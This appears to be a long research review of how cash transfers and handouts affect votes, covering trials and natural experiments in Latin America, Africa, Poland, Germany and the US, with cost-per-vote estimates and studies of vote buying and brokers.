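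People reported all these votes to an interviewer. Those without a grant might have exaggerated their loyalty in the hope of getting one later. But then they should also have exaggerated how much they liked the ruling party, and on that question they differed little from people with a grant. The official results, if anything, point the opposite way from the reported votes. Museveni did 2.2 points better in parishes where a group had won a grant, although the difference was not significant and recipients were usually less than 1% of the local population.

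Blattman and colleagues considered whether recipients had credited someone other than the government. The World Bank had financed the programme with a loan and helped to design it. Among applicants without a grant, 56% thought the president, his party or the national government was mainly responsible for the wider development fund behind the programme, and 32% named a foreign donor. Grant winners were slightly more likely to name a donor. The move towards the opposition was about twice as large among people who did not credit the government, but the difference could be due to chance. Misattribution could explain why recipients were not grateful to Museveni, but it would not give them a reason to campaign for his rivals.

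The version published in 2018 also suggests that group members may have influenced one another's politics. Recipients had to apply, plan and buy equipment together, which would have given them opportunities to talk. But groups that applied unsuccessfully met just as often, and in the earlier version opposition support had no clear relation to how well a group cooperated.

Blattman and colleagues favour financial independence as the explanation. In Uganda, jobs, contracts and cash at election time come mostly from the ruling party. A tailor with a steady income can do without these favours and support the opposition openly. Two results fit this account. Recipients' actions changed more than their opinions, which suggests that the grants let people act on views they already held. Applicants who earned more were also more likely to support the opposition, and allowing for income reduced the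 estimated effect of the grants by a quarter. However, recipients reported closer ties to patrons, which does not fit the account. The explanation remains a hypothesis that the researchers formed after seeing the results.

If this is right, the form of a payment matters as much as its size. Nobody could take the Ugandan grant back once the group had spent it on sewing machines. A monthly payment that the giver can stop might have the opposite effect, because recipients would have something to lose.

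### From a few hundred villages to a whole country

The Mexican and Philippine trials used official vote counts, which avoid misreporting in interviews but show only how places voted. The Ugandan survey relied on individuals' own reports of what they did. None of the trials observed how an individual voted.

The recipients were very poor, so modest sums made a large difference to them. Progresa and the Philippine programme added about a quarter to a household's income, and the Ugandan grant was worth a year's income. A payment on Progresa's scale would be $20,000 a year for an American household with an income of $80,000. The size of the transfer seems to affect how people vote. *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution* (Galiani, Hajj and colleagues, 2016) compared two trials in Honduras and found that smaller transfers before the 2001 election changed neither turnout nor the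 incumbent's vote share, while larger ones before the 2013 election increased both. A single cheque for $1,000 might therefore do little in a rich country, even if monthly payments won votes in rural Mexico.

In every case a government ran the programme and stood for election afterwards. Voters may judge a company's motives differently, and a large, privately funded US experiment provides some evidence on this. Among these trials, the closest parallel to a company is the World Bank, which funded the programme in Uganda, where many recipients credited the government. If an AI company paid for a public programme, officials might get most of the credit, as the Philippine mayors did for money that was not theirs.

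A lottery also cannot measure a response that both groups share. Suppose a new programme raises the president's vote by five points in villages that receive it and by four points elsewhere, because people there approve of it or expect to join. The estimated effect would be one point, although the president gained at least four everywhere. A trial can also overstate the gain. If voters elsewhere resent the cost and the president's vote falls by two points there, the estimated effect would be seven points, although the president gained only five in the villages that received the programme.

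These shared responses would matter most for a payment to everyone. The trials were far too small to change how parties campaigned. Progresa's trial covered one village in 200, and Uganda's grants went to about 5,500 people in a country of 30 million. A payment to a whole electorate would be a central issue in the election. Opponents could promise to match it, raise it or change who controlled it, and a voter who wanted the money would then have no reason to prefer the party that had introduced it.

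## Comparisons across places, and what the studies show together

Brazil never ran a lottery for Bolsa Família, its counterpart to Mexico's Progresa. By October 2006 the programme reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population. Municipalities register families, but the federal government decides which ones qualify and pays them through banks. Without a lottery, researchers have to estimate the programme's effect on votes by comparing places that received more of it with places that received less, and the estimates depend heavily on how they choose the places.

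### Two estimates for Brazil

To separate the effect of the transfers from that of poverty, Zucco's *When Payouts Pay Off* compares municipalities with similar predicted coverage, based on their level of development, the government's coverage target and other characteristics. It treats the remaining differences in coverage as chance. For each extra percentage point of families covered, the governing party's presidential candidate gained about 0.12 points in 2002 and 0.18 in 2010.

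Surveys gave similar results. Among the poorest voters in 2006, an estimated 79% of recipients supported President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, against 61% of comparable non-recipients. In 2010 the figures for Dilma Rousseff, Lula's chosen successor, were 64% and 53%.

Recipients in Brazil seem to have rewarded the presidential candidate of whichever party was governing while the money arrived. Before 2003 Brazil had smaller transfer programmes under the centre-right PSDB, whose candidate gained votes from them in 2002 but still lost to Lula. Lula's Workers' Party merged those programmes into Bolsa Família and gained votes from it in 2006 and 2010. Zucco found no effect on the governing party's vote for Congress or on how many people identified with it.

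Zucco's method works only if he has accounted for everything else that distinguishes high-coverage municipalities. Erick Baumgartner, in a study he summarises for Economy of Francesco, instead uses a change in how the government set each municipality's quota of recipients. Until 2009 the government based the quotas on the 2000 census and state-level surveys. It then adopted a new way of estimating local poverty, while raising the national target from about 11.1 million families to 13.7 million. Baumgartner calculated the quota each municipality would have had under the old method, and compared places that gained a lot from the switch with places that gained less.

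| Outcome | Effect of gaining more from the new formula, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Programme coverage | about +4 at first |
| Turnout in the 2010 presidential election | +0.3 |
| Vote for the president's party, 2010 | +0.2 to +0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| Vote for the president's party, 2014 | close to zero |
| Vote for sitting governors' parties, and for mayors' parties in 2012 and 2016 | close to zero |

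At Zucco's rates, four more points of coverage should have added 0.5 to 0.7 points to the vote for the president's party, about twice what Baumgartner found. But when Zucco allowed for how each municipality had voted in 2006, his estimate for 2010 fell from 0.18 to 0.08, which would predict about 0.3 points. He considered the lower rate too low because Bolsa Família had already influenced the 2006 vote. That is less of a problem for Baumgartner, who studied extra coverage added after 2006. The higher rate therefore probably includes some votes that the Workers' Party won for other reasons. Families who joined after 2009 may also have had less time to become grateful than those who joined earlier.

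The result for mayors differs from that in the Philippines, where mayors claimed credit for a national programme and apparently gained votes from it. Brazilians were harder to mislead, since 84% of survey respondents knew by the 2010 election that Bolsa Família was a federal programme.

### When families lose the money

A 2013 eligibility review removed more than 700,000 families from Bolsa Família. Baumgartner compared polling areas that lost many recipients with areas that lost few. In the 2012 mayoral elections, the Workers' Party had done better in the areas that would later lose the most recipients. That advantage was gone by 2016 and still absent in 2020. Blank and spoiled votes in 2016 were slightly more common where more families had lost the money.

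This is what we would expect if voters punish a loss more than they reward a gain. If so, a giver who started a payment and later stopped it could end up less popular than one who never paid.

The evidence is weaker than for the 2009 expansion, however, because the families who lost benefits were not selected by anything close to chance. Areas with many ineligible recipients may have differed from other areas in ways that affected later votes. The Workers' Party was also in serious trouble by 2016, after corruption scandals, a recession and Rousseff's impeachment. A party losing support everywhere usually has the most support to lose where it was strongest, so its advantage in those areas could have disappeared even if no one had been removed. Some voters may also have been angry to learn that ineligible neighbours had been receiving money, rather than angry about losing benefits themselves.

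### Voters who are not paid

A targeted payment leaves out most voters, some of whom pay for it through their taxes. Corrêa and Cheibub (2016), in *The Anti-Incumbent Effects of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs*, used surveys from nearly every Latin American country to study recipients and non-recipients. Recipients were more likely to support the incumbent. But the programmes also seemed to drive some of the incumbent's previous supporters to the opposition, so the overall effect on the incumbent's national vote could be positive or negative. Surveys alone cannot show whether these voters turned against the government because of the transfers, since people who already opposed a government may come to dislike its transfers too.

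National election results show no clear gain for incumbents. Correa, in *Conditional Cash Transfer Programs, the Economy, and Presidential Elections in Latin America*, examined 84 presidential elections in 18 countries between 1990 and 2010. Twenty-nine of the outgoing administrations had invested in cash transfers, and their parties did no better than the others after he allowed for the economy. This comparison could easily miss a modest effect, though. A programme covering 20% of households would add one point to the incumbent's vote at the lower end of Baumgartner's estimates, and 3.6 points at Zucco's highest rate. Recessions and scandals can move a party's vote far more between elections.

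Brazil's 2014 election suggests how people outside a programme can distort estimates of its effect. Zucco (2015), in *The Impacts of Conditional Cash Transfers in Four Presidential Elections (2002–2014)*, again compared both individuals and municipalities. Recipients were about 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-recipients to vote for Rousseff, much as in 2010. That gap implied that the programme had swayed 2.8 million votes, while the comparison of municipalities implied 8.1 million, more than her winning margin in the runoff.

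Zucco suggests that better-off voters had become more divided, turning against Rousseff in places with few recipients, such as São Paulo, and supporting her at higher rates in places with many. The gap in her support between high-coverage and low-coverage municipalities would then widen even if no recipient changed their vote. He could test this only with simulations, and other government spending in the same municipalities could have produced the same pattern. If he is right, comparing municipalities can make a backlash in one place look like a gain for the incumbent in another.

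Phillips (2025), in *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence*, avoided this problem by comparing individuals within the same municipality. Bolsa Família has a waiting list because budgets and local quotas limit the number of recipients. In 2017 Phillips's team surveyed 1,881 people from poor households in 27 municipalities in Brazil's north-east. He matched recipients with similar people who had qualified but were still waiting. The two groups did not detectably differ in how they had voted for mayor or in whether they intended to vote for the Workers' Party in the next presidential election. However, 94% of recipients rejected a hypothetical offer to buy their vote, compared with 79% of those waiting.

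This evidence against gratitude is weaker than it looks. The Workers' Party was out of office by 2017, so the question about the presidency tested loyalty to the party that had created Bolsa Família, not to the government that was paying for it. Zucco's results suggest there would be little of that loyalty. There were also at most about 320 people on the waiting list, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

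Where the share of residents receiving the transfer was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of backing the sitting mayor were 65% lower among non-recipients and 63% lower among recipients. For a mayor with 21% support, the survey average, that would mean about 9% instead.

Phillips explains this by the risk of opposing a mayor who trades jobs and services for support. A resident who votes against such a mayor gains nothing unless enough others do the same. As more neighbours get an income that the mayor cannot take away, everyone, including those who receive nothing, becomes more confident that the mayor can lose. The theory is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing only 27 municipalities, whose coverage was not random. A drop from 21% to 9% also seems too large for the transfers alone to have caused. Earlier research by Frey, which Phillips cites, likewise found that mayors lost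 support as coverage grew, whereas Baumgartner found no effect on mayors.

### Poland's child benefit

Most of these recipients were poor people in developing countries. Poland is a better guide to how voters in a rich country might react. In April 2016 the new government of Law and Justice (PiS), a right-wing populist party, began paying families about $125 a month for each child under 18 after the first. Low-income families also received it for their first child. The sum equalled 34% of monthly disposable income per person, and the programme cost about 1.2% of national income.

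Municipalities with more eligible children received more money per resident. In *When Populists Deliver on Their Promises*, Gromadzki, Sałach and Brzeziński (2022) checked whether PiS's share of all eligible voters grew more in those places between the 2011 and 2019 elections.

An extra $100 a year per resident raised the PiS vote by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 1.0 to 2.6. Turnout rose by 1.4 points, so most of the gain seems to have come from people who had not voted before. In the average municipality, the benefit raised the PiS vote by 2.7 points, about a sixth of its total gain since 2011.

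Places with many children are often religious and conservative, so they might have moved towards PiS anyway. Gromadzki and colleagues tested for this. They found that between 2007 and 2011, places that later received more money had not swung towards the party any more than others. They also controlled for the number of teenagers in 2011 who would be too old for the benefit by 2016, since their parents presumably had similar values but got no money for them. Still, the estimated effect shrank from 7.0 points to 1.8 as they accounted for more differences between municipalities, and the true effect could be smaller again if they missed an important one.

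PiS made the benefit a central promise of its 2015 campaign, but the places that stood to gain most did not swing towards the party noticeably more than others that year. They did so only after the money arrived. A promise to share future AI wealth might likewise win few votes until people receive money.

Some of the support looks like gratitude. The benefit had a similar effect in the 2019 elections to the European Parliament, which has no say over Polish child benefits. Voters might have used that election to send a message to the national government, so this result alone is not conclusive. The results for individual candidates are stronger evidence. Two PiS candidates closely associated with the programme, the former prime minister Beata Szydło and the former family minister Elżbieta Rafalska, gained extra votes where families had received more, while ministers with unrelated jobs did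 not.

The effect was strongest in low-income municipalities and undetectable in the richest. When the government extended the benefit in July 2019 to first children in better-off families, it gained less support than it had from the original programme. Both results fit the simple model of voters' choices, in which a fixed sum wins fewer votes among richer people.

Gromadzki and colleagues calculate that PiS would have lost its majority in 2019 without the programme. It won 235 of 460 seats, four more than it needed, so even a small effect could have been decisive. Their calculation assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed and that childless voters did not react to the programme, though they concede that some may not have voted because of it. PiS lost its majority in 2023 even though families were still receiving the money.

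### Landslides that follow a payment

The state government of Bihar, in India, paid 10,000 rupees each to millions of women in the weeks before the November 2025 election, and the governing alliance won by a landslide. The result does not show how many votes the payments won, because the alliance might have won without them. Zimmermann (2021), cited by Gromadzki and colleagues, found that long exposure to an older national anti-poverty scheme in India reduced support for the government.

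Comparisons across places can lead to badly wrong conclusions, as they did after Brazil's 2006 election. Lula did best where Bolsa Família covered the most families, and according to Correa, it became a mainstream view that the programme was the most important cause of his re-election. Zucco later estimated that it had swayed between 2.6 and 3.2 million votes, too few to change the result.

### The pooled evidence

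In *Do anti-poverty policies sway voters?*, Araújo (2021) combined 35 estimates from ten studies of conditional cash transfers in six countries in Latin America and Asia. All ten were randomised trials or relied on cut-offs. On average, the transfers increased support for incumbents.

The estimates were larger in observational studies, in unpublished manuscripts and in political science articles. Observational estimates are more likely to include the effects of things other than the money, which is a reason to expect the true effect to be below the average. If journals had been rejecting studies that found small effects, the unpublished estimates should have been smaller than the published ones, and Araújo also found no sign of such a bias. With only ten studies, though, one or two unusual results could account for any of these differences.

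A positive average also doesn't reliably predict how much support any particular programme will win. In Brazil and Poland, payments were still arriving when people voted, and the government was widely known to be responsible for them. Uganda's grant, which did not increase support for the president, was a single payment, and Mexico's health insurance had cross-party backing. These differences suggest that a payment wins the most support when it is ongoing and voters associate it with one party. But the programmes also differed in size, how poor the recipients were and how strong the opposition was, and there are too few programmes to separate these influences.

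### What an added vote costs

Dividing the money spent by the votes gained gives a rough price per added vote. If a place has 1,000 households that each cast one vote, a four-point rise in coverage means 40 more households get the payment. If the incumbent's vote share rises by 0.2 points, the incumbent gains two votes. That is one added vote for every 20 households paid, or $20,000 a vote if each household receives $1,000.

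Most households have more than one voter, and Zucco assumes two for each recipient family. If every household cast two votes, the same 0.2 points would be four votes, and the price would fall to $10,000. The table shows how the price varies with the estimate.

| Estimate for Brazil | Added vote share per point of coverage | Cost per vote, one voter per household | Cost per vote, two voters per household |
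|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner, lower figure for 2010 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Baumgartner, upper figure for 2010 | 0.075 | $13,300 | $6,700 |
| Zucco, 2010, allowing for the 2006 vote | 0.08 | $12,500 | $6,300 |
| Zucco, 2010, main estimate | 0.18 | $5,600 | $2,800 |
| No effect, which Baumgartner cannot rule out | 0 | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

These prices depend on three assumptions: that one payment of $1,000 has the same effect as the monthly payments Brazilian families received over a year or more, that people who are not paid don't change their votes, and that each extra payment wins as much support as the last. The last assumption is doubtful. Zucco found that an extra 100 reais a year per resident was worth as much as 15 points to the governing party's candidate in 2002, but only 6.5 points in 2010, when spending was much higher.

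For Poland, the cost per vote can be estimated from money the government actually spent. The country has about 38 million people, of whom about 30 million can vote. Paying $100 per resident would cost $3.8 billion, and a gain of 1.8% of eligible voters is 540,000 votes, or about $7,000 a vote, with a 95% range of roughly $5,000 to $12,500. That covers only one year of payments. PiS had been paying for three and a half years by the 2019 election, so the full cost of each added vote was probably $25,000 or more.

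The price of a vote would be higher in a richer country. Seven thousand dollars was about 1.6 times a Polish person's yearly disposable income when the programme began. American disposable income is roughly $65,000 a person, so the same ratio would give a price of about $100,000 a vote for each year of payments. The simple model of voters' choices gave a fairly close figure, about one year's income, but it assumed a single payment and that voters gave the giver full credit.

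A government can accept such prices because it spends public money and because the payments also reduce poverty. Child poverty in Poland fell after the benefit began. A private donor who wanted only votes would get few for the money. At $20,000 a vote, the $79 million that AI campaign groups spent on the 2026 midterms would have added about 4,000 votes, or 58 in each of the 68 seats they targeted. At $100,000 a vote, it would have added about 12 per seat.

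## Studies that follow support over several years

The cost of buying a vote depends on how long the voter's support lasts. If a $7,000 payment gains a supporter who returns to their old party at the next election, the giver has to pay again to keep that vote, so each vote costs much more than it would if the supporter stayed for life. Most of the studies described so far measured support only once, usually while the money was still arriving, so they don't show how long it lasts. Other researchers have measured support repeatedly, sometimes for years after the payments ended.

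### After the payments end

Uruguay's anti-poverty programme, PANES, had an end date from the start. The left-wing Frente Amplio coalition launched it in April 2005, a month after taking office, and closed it in December 2007. It paid each household about $70 a month, more than half the average income applicants had reported. About 70% of the households also got a card worth $15 to $41 a month for food. Some 102,000 households took part, nearly a tenth of the country. The programme cost 0.4% of national income a year.

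The eligibility score predicted each household's income from its schooling, housing, possessions and similar facts. Researchers wrote the formula only after officials had surveyed the applicants, so no family could have tailored its answers to qualify. Almost every applicant household below the cut-off got the money, and almost none above it did.

Manacorda and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 households near the cut-off in late 2006 and early 2007. They went back in February and March 2008, up to three months after the programme had closed. Both times they asked whether the current government was worse than the previous one, the same or better, and scored the answers as 0, 0.5 and 1. In the version published in 2011, they report that recipients favoured the government by 11 to 13 percentage points more than households that had just missed out. In the 2009 working paper, the gap was 11 to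 14 points in the first survey and 8 to 12 in the second.

The second figure measures the lasting effect of having received more in the past, not whether people stay loyal when they get nothing. In January 2008 a new programme began paying poor families with children about $67 a month, and it accepted roughly 55% of households on both sides of the old cut-off. By the second survey the two groups had similar incomes and similar chances of receiving money. Some former recipients still had their food cards, but the gap was about 8 points even when they are excluded.

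Some of the gap could reflect resentment among households that narrowly failed to qualify. Manacorda and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because those households trusted the president about as much as similar people in a national survey did. Recipients might also have praised the government to protect their benefits. To reduce that risk, the interviewers introduced themselves as university students and asked about PANES only at the end.

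A more serious limit is that the study measured support with a survey question rather than votes. Uruguay held no national election during the study, and the ministry thought it inappropriate to ask people how they would vote. The question also had people compare the government with an earlier one that had ruled through a deep economic crisis. Recipients did express more confidence in the president, by about 9 points, and in national surveys people with such confidence were more likely to plan to vote for the Frente Amplio. The payments probably won some votes, but the number is unknown.

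Recipients also did not credit every institution equally. Their confidence in the ministry that had designed the programme was 19 points higher, but the survey detected no gain for the social security administration, which handed out the money.

In a January 2009 draft, Manacorda and colleagues reported a gap of 21 to 28 points, about double their later estimate. They note in the revision that a change in the sample had left the main results intact, so the difference may come from the scoring. Scoring answers as −1, 0 and 1 would produce exactly twice the gap. The draft also put the cost of one extra supporter at about $2,000 a year, a third of Uruguay's income per person. In the revision, they dropped that estimate and wrote that they were "reluctant" to calculate one. Better-off voters who paid for the programme might have turned against the government, and people who say they support a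 government may not vote for it.

The effects of flood aid in Germany can be tracked for much longer than three months, using real votes. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded, about five weeks before a federal election that many people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD) to lose. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a relief fund of €7.1 billion. Affected households quickly received €500 per person, up to €2,000 per household, with more to follow. The fund had paid out all its money by the end of 2003.

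In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) compared the SPD's vote in the 29 flooded districts with its vote in the rest of the country, using the 1998 election as the starting point. Between 1994 and 1998, the party's vote had changed by almost exactly the same amount in both groups of districts, which suggests the two groups would have kept moving together without the flood.

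| Election | Extra SPD vote in flooded districts, in percentage points | With all control variables | 95% range with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | +7.1 | +6.8 | 5.4 to 8.1 |
| 2005 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
| 2009 | +1.3 | +0.7 | −0.2 to 1.7 |

The gain fell from 7.1 points to 2.0 by the next election, three years later, and by 2009 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Over those three years, roughly a third of the remaining support disappeared each year. At that rate, a gain of 12.5 points, the middle of the first Uruguayan estimate, would still be about 11 points after three months. The persistence in Uruguay is therefore compatible with a gain that disappears within a few years.

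Counting later votes only slightly lowers the estimated cost per vote. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate that the aid cost about €61,300 per vote gained in 2002, and €48,600 per vote when they include the votes that carried over to 2005.

They regard their results as an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, because the aid was large, came just before the vote and was easy to credit to the government. Cash was also only part of the government's response. Voters had seen soldiers reinforcing dams and a chancellor who seemed to be in charge. The later estimates are less certain because all but two of the flooded districts were in the former East Germany, so anything else that swayed eastern voters in 2005 or 2009 could have hidden some of the lasting gain or exaggerated it.

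### While the payments continue

A gain in support can also fade while the payments continue. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a US federal programme, pays low-income workers through their tax refunds. Many states have added their own credits, usually a fixed percentage of the federal one. A 10% state credit would have added $643 for a family that received the federal maximum of $6,431 in 2018.

Rendleman and Yoder (2025), in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?*, compared elections for governor from 1990 to 2018 in counties whose state had introduced a credit with those in counties whose state had not. They detected no gain for the party of the governor who introduced the credit when they averaged over all the years after adoption (95% range −4.2 to 2.9 points). But one year after adoption, that party's vote share was 9.9 points higher (4.6 to 15.3). The effect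 returned to zero in later years, although families could still claim the credit.

That first gain is suspiciously large. People who claim the credit are a small part of the population and vote less than others, so their gratitude alone could hardly add ten points to a governor's vote. Most states elect a governor only every four years, so the estimates for the first and third years come largely from different states and do not show the same governors losing popularity. The overall average is more reliable, though it does not rule out a lasting gain of up to three points.

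In surveys from 2008 to 2018, approval of the governor also rose by about 5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who qualified for a new state credit. It rose by a similar amount among people who did not qualify, although that result could be due to chance. Among those who qualified, the rise was larger where the law required that workers be notified about the credit. These figures are averages over the years after adoption and come from only five states that changed their policy, so they cannot show whether approval faded as votes did.

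Rendleman and Yoder also looked at states that changed the size of an existing credit and found no effect on votes or approval. If that holds elsewhere, a giver cannot easily renew people's gratitude by increasing a payment they already receive.

A policy that gains votes as a promise can lose them once it is carried out. *The Contingent Electoral Impacts of Programmatic Policies* covers an expansion of secondary schooling in Tanzania, which is a public service, not cash. The policy gained the governing party 2 percentage points in 2005, when it was a campaign promise, but lost it 1.4 points in 2010, after the schools had opened to more pupils. By 2015 there was no discernible effect. The researchers attribute the loss to how the government carried out the policy.

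In Poland, by contrast, the governing party gained votes from its child benefit only after the money arrived. Cash is probably less likely to disappoint people than schooling is, because a family can see at once whether it has received the full amount. Late or missing payments could still anger people who had voted for the promised money.

### Food Stamps after fifty years

The original US Food Stamp programme seems to have influenced voters for far longer than any of these. It helped poor people buy food and spread county by county between 1961 and 1975. *Dissecting Racial Politicization* (Avenancio-León, Howard and Mullins, 2026) used the records of 175 million people registered to vote in 2020 to compare people who were already adults when their county joined with people who turned 18 once the programme was established there.

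Because counties joined the Food Stamp programme in different years, the comparison can separate the effect of the programme from that of age. Two people born in 1950 lived through the same national events at the same age, but one might have been a child of 15 when her county joined in 1965, and the other an adult of 23 when his joined in 1973.

White voters who were adults when the programme arrived were more likely to be registered Republicans in 2020 and to vote as Republicans. Black voters of the same age were more likely to register and vote as Democrats. The programme, which a Democratic administration had started, apparently created lasting supporters among Black voters and lasting opponents among white voters. The effect was strongest among those alive at the time and weakened with each later generation.

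The study measures the effect of living in a county with the programme, and most of those residents never received Food Stamps, so this effect is different from recipients' gratitude. The study also compares older voters with younger ones who had lived with the programme all their adult lives, so it cannot show how either group would have voted if Food Stamps had never existed. People who were adults at the time were at least 63 by 2020, and many had presumably moved to another county, which would blur the comparison.

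Avenancio-León and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of competition between two parties. When a policy is new, voters know little about its results, so they form an opinion from what politicians tell them and then keep it. The party that opposes the policy gains the most by turning the larger group, here white voters, against it. The party that introduced the policy answers some of these attacks but puts relatively more effort into the smaller group. The two groups' opinions therefore diverge even if the policy treats them identically. People who come of age later can judge the policy by its results, so the parties have less influence on their opinions.

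Evidence from the period partly supports this account. Members of the House of Representatives from both parties mentioned Food Stamps more often after the programme reached the counties they represented, although they may simply have been answering questions from constituents. The Democratic share of the House vote rose by about 5 points in the first election after a county joined. Survey results are harder to reconcile with that gain. As the programme spread through a state, approval of the Democrats in Congress fell by an estimated 21 points on average, but rose by about 80 among Black respondents. These estimates are too large to take literally, but their directions match the later split.

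### Why some support lasts

These results seem to conflict partly because they concern different kinds of support. In Uruguay, Germany and the American states, support rose for whoever had provided the money, but no study has shown that these gains last more than a few years. The half-century effect of Food Stamps is a division between groups of voters, one of which moved away from the party that had provided the benefit.

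Novelty could explain the early gains. A family notices a new refund because its income has changed, but after a few years the refund is part of its normal budget. People also learn more from a payment when they did not expect it from that politician. Rendleman and Yoder found signs that Republican governors gained more from tax credits than Democrats did, particularly where many people claimed them. This may be because voters already expected Democrats to support such benefits. Likewise, in the learning model used for Uruguay, the first payment changes people's expectations more than the tenth does.

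Individuals get used to a payment, and the electorate also changes as new voters replace old ones. If people vote from age 18 until about 80, then 20 years after a payment begins, roughly a third of voters have received or seen it for their whole adult lives and have no earlier hardship to compare it with. The weaker effects of Food Stamps on later generations fit this explanation, though the party model also predicts them.

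Other parties' responses may matter even more. Rendleman and Yoder suggest that governors' gains may have disappeared because rival parties came to accept the credits. If other parties attack the payment, it remains an election issue and its beneficiaries have a reason to stay loyal, but its opponents also have a reason to organise. A payment might therefore be popular but win few votes, or be divisive and both win and lose many.

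None of the studies tested these explanations against each other. The programmes also differed in size and in who paid for them. Only the German study followed the same places through three elections after a single round of aid.

### What it would take to keep support

Someone who needs support for only a short time can largely ignore these problems. For example, a company that wants a town to approve a project next month needs gratitude to last only until then. The German case suggests that a large payment just before a decision has its greatest effect around the time of that decision.

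Buying support for decades is much harder. Suppose recipients respond only to the part of a payment that exceeds what they expect, and that their expectations close half the gap each year. A constant $1,000 a year soon loses nearly all its effect. To keep the same effect, the giver has to raise the payment by $500 every year.

| Year | Unexpected part of a constant $1,000 | Payment needed to keep $1,000 unexpected | Cost of that payment for 340 million people |
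|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 2 | $500 | $1,500 | $510 billion |
| 3 | $250 | $2,000 | $680 billion |
| 5 | $63 | $3,000 | $1.02 trillion |
| 10 | $2 | $5,500 | $1.87 trillion |

The rate of one half is only an illustration. If expectations closed a fifth of the gap each year, the payment would have to grow by $200 a year instead. The calculation may also be too favourable to the giver, since voters did not reward American governors for enlarging a credit that already existed. People who received regular increases would probably come to expect those too.

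Stopping the payments might lose the giver more support than the payments still win, if voters punish losses as they may have done after benefits were removed in Brazil. In Uruguay, the government ended its programme without an obvious backlash among recipients. Only 3% of them had believed that the payments were permanent, and 57% knew that they were temporary. The replacement programme must also have made the loss easier to bear. Announcing an end date may protect a giver from blame, but the giver then can't use the payment to hold support indefinitely.

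People may become more dependent on cash transfers even as their gratitude fades. A family that has built its budget around $1,000 a month may avoid upsetting the payer long after it has stopped feeling grateful.

Support that fades can also have lasting consequences if it coincides with an election. Schröder's coalition won 306 seats in 2002, four more than it needed for a majority. The flood relief may not have decided that result, but the coalition governed for three more years, and by then most of the votes the relief had won were gone.

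## Vote buying, felt obligation and the secret ballot

Someone who hands out cash in the week before an election needs gratitude to last only a few days. The practice is common. In surveys from 17 African countries, an average of 18.3% of people said that someone had offered them a gift or money for their vote, according to Guardado and Wantchekon (2021), in *Do gifts buy votes?*

The secret ballot lets voters take a candidate's money and vote for someone else. Candidates may still pay because recipients feel obliged to return the favour, because local agents can observe much of what voters do, or because voters hope for more favours if the candidate wins.

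### What a secret ballot hides

A secret ballot hides which candidate a person chose, but not whether the person turned up. A buyer can pay known supporters to vote and then drive them to the polling station. A buyer can also pay known opponents to stay at home, as happened in New York State in the period studied by Cox and Kousser, whose work Vicente (2007) cites in *Is Vote Buying Effective?*

Political scientists call the agents who do this work brokers. *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely* (Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 438 brokers in Uganda after the 2016 elections. About 30% said they had taken voters to the polls. Another 28% said they had defeated the secret ballot by casting ballots for recipients who pretended to be illiterate so that the broker could enter the booth with them. The sample was not representative, so these figures may not hold for Ugandan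 brokers in general.

Candidates can also use official results to judge paid voters as a group. Suppose a broker pays 200 voters at a polling station and the candidate gets only 90 votes there. At least 110 of the paid voters broke the bargain. The results don't show which ones, but the candidate can replace the broker or stop spending money in that village. Ugandan campaign managers judged their brokers by local results.

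The promise of a job if the mayor wins works like the half-banknotes that some vote buyers hand out, because the voter gains only if the candidate wins. According to IGC's *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*, such favours are usually part of a long relationship, which makes the bargain easier to enforce. But one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a selfish voter could back the rival and still hope to get the job, unless the broker has some idea of who was loyal.

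### Whom brokers pay in Paraguay

Brokers would waste less money if they could find people who return favors without supervision. In *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, Finan and Schechter (2011) tested whether brokers in rural Paraguay find such people. In 2002, villagers had played a game for real money. One player received 8,000 guaraníes, about $1.60, and could send some of it to an anonymous second player. The researchers tripled the amount sent. Before learning what had arrived, the second player said how much they would give back for each possible amount.

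Finan and Schechter measured reciprocity by how much more a person would return to someone who had been kind. They took the average share that each person would return after a large transfer and subtracted the share after the smallest one, so that people who return a lot in every case wouldn't score highly just for being generous. Someone who would return 45% of a large transfer and 35% of the smallest would score 0.10. Finan and Schechter counted negative scores as zero.

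In a survey the year after Paraguay's November 2006 municipal elections, 26% of villagers said a party had offered them money, food, medicine or something similar. The average offer was worth $48, or about two weeks' farm wages. Finan and Schechter could match survey answers to results from games measuring reciprocity for 140 people. About 23% of this group reported an offer. Those who were one standard deviation more reciprocal, a typical difference between two villagers, were 9.6 percentage points more likely to report one. Controlling for wealth, schooling, party and other traits hardly changed the estimate, but its 95% confidence interval was wide, roughly 2 to 18 points.

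People played the game anonymously and only once, so nobody could return money in the hope of a later favour. The score therefore measures something close to felt obligation. The main result concerns whom brokers approach, not how those people vote. Finan and Schechter could check the votes of only 22 people who had accepted a gift. The more reciprocal ones were more likely to have voted for the party that paid them, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. Brokers might also have been paying for turnout, since reciprocal people would be cheaper to mobilise as well as to persuade.

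Finan and Schechter also interviewed 38 brokers, who had lived in their villages for 39 years on average. The brokers could name a villager's spouse 84% of the time and usually knew which party the villager supported. They were much worse at predicting how much each person would give to an anonymous neighbour. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.08 with the actual amounts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

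Brokers and villagers also disagreed about who had received offers. Brokers were only about five percentage points more likely to say a villager had received an offer if the villager also said so. The link with reciprocity appeared in both sets of reports, which makes it more credible than if it had appeared in only one.

Fear that someone would find out how they voted probably does not explain the Paraguayan villagers' behavior. Only 54% of villagers at first said their ballot was secret, but the question was confusing, and 81% said so after the researchers reworded it. Brokers were also no more likely to approach villagers who doubted that the ballot was secret.

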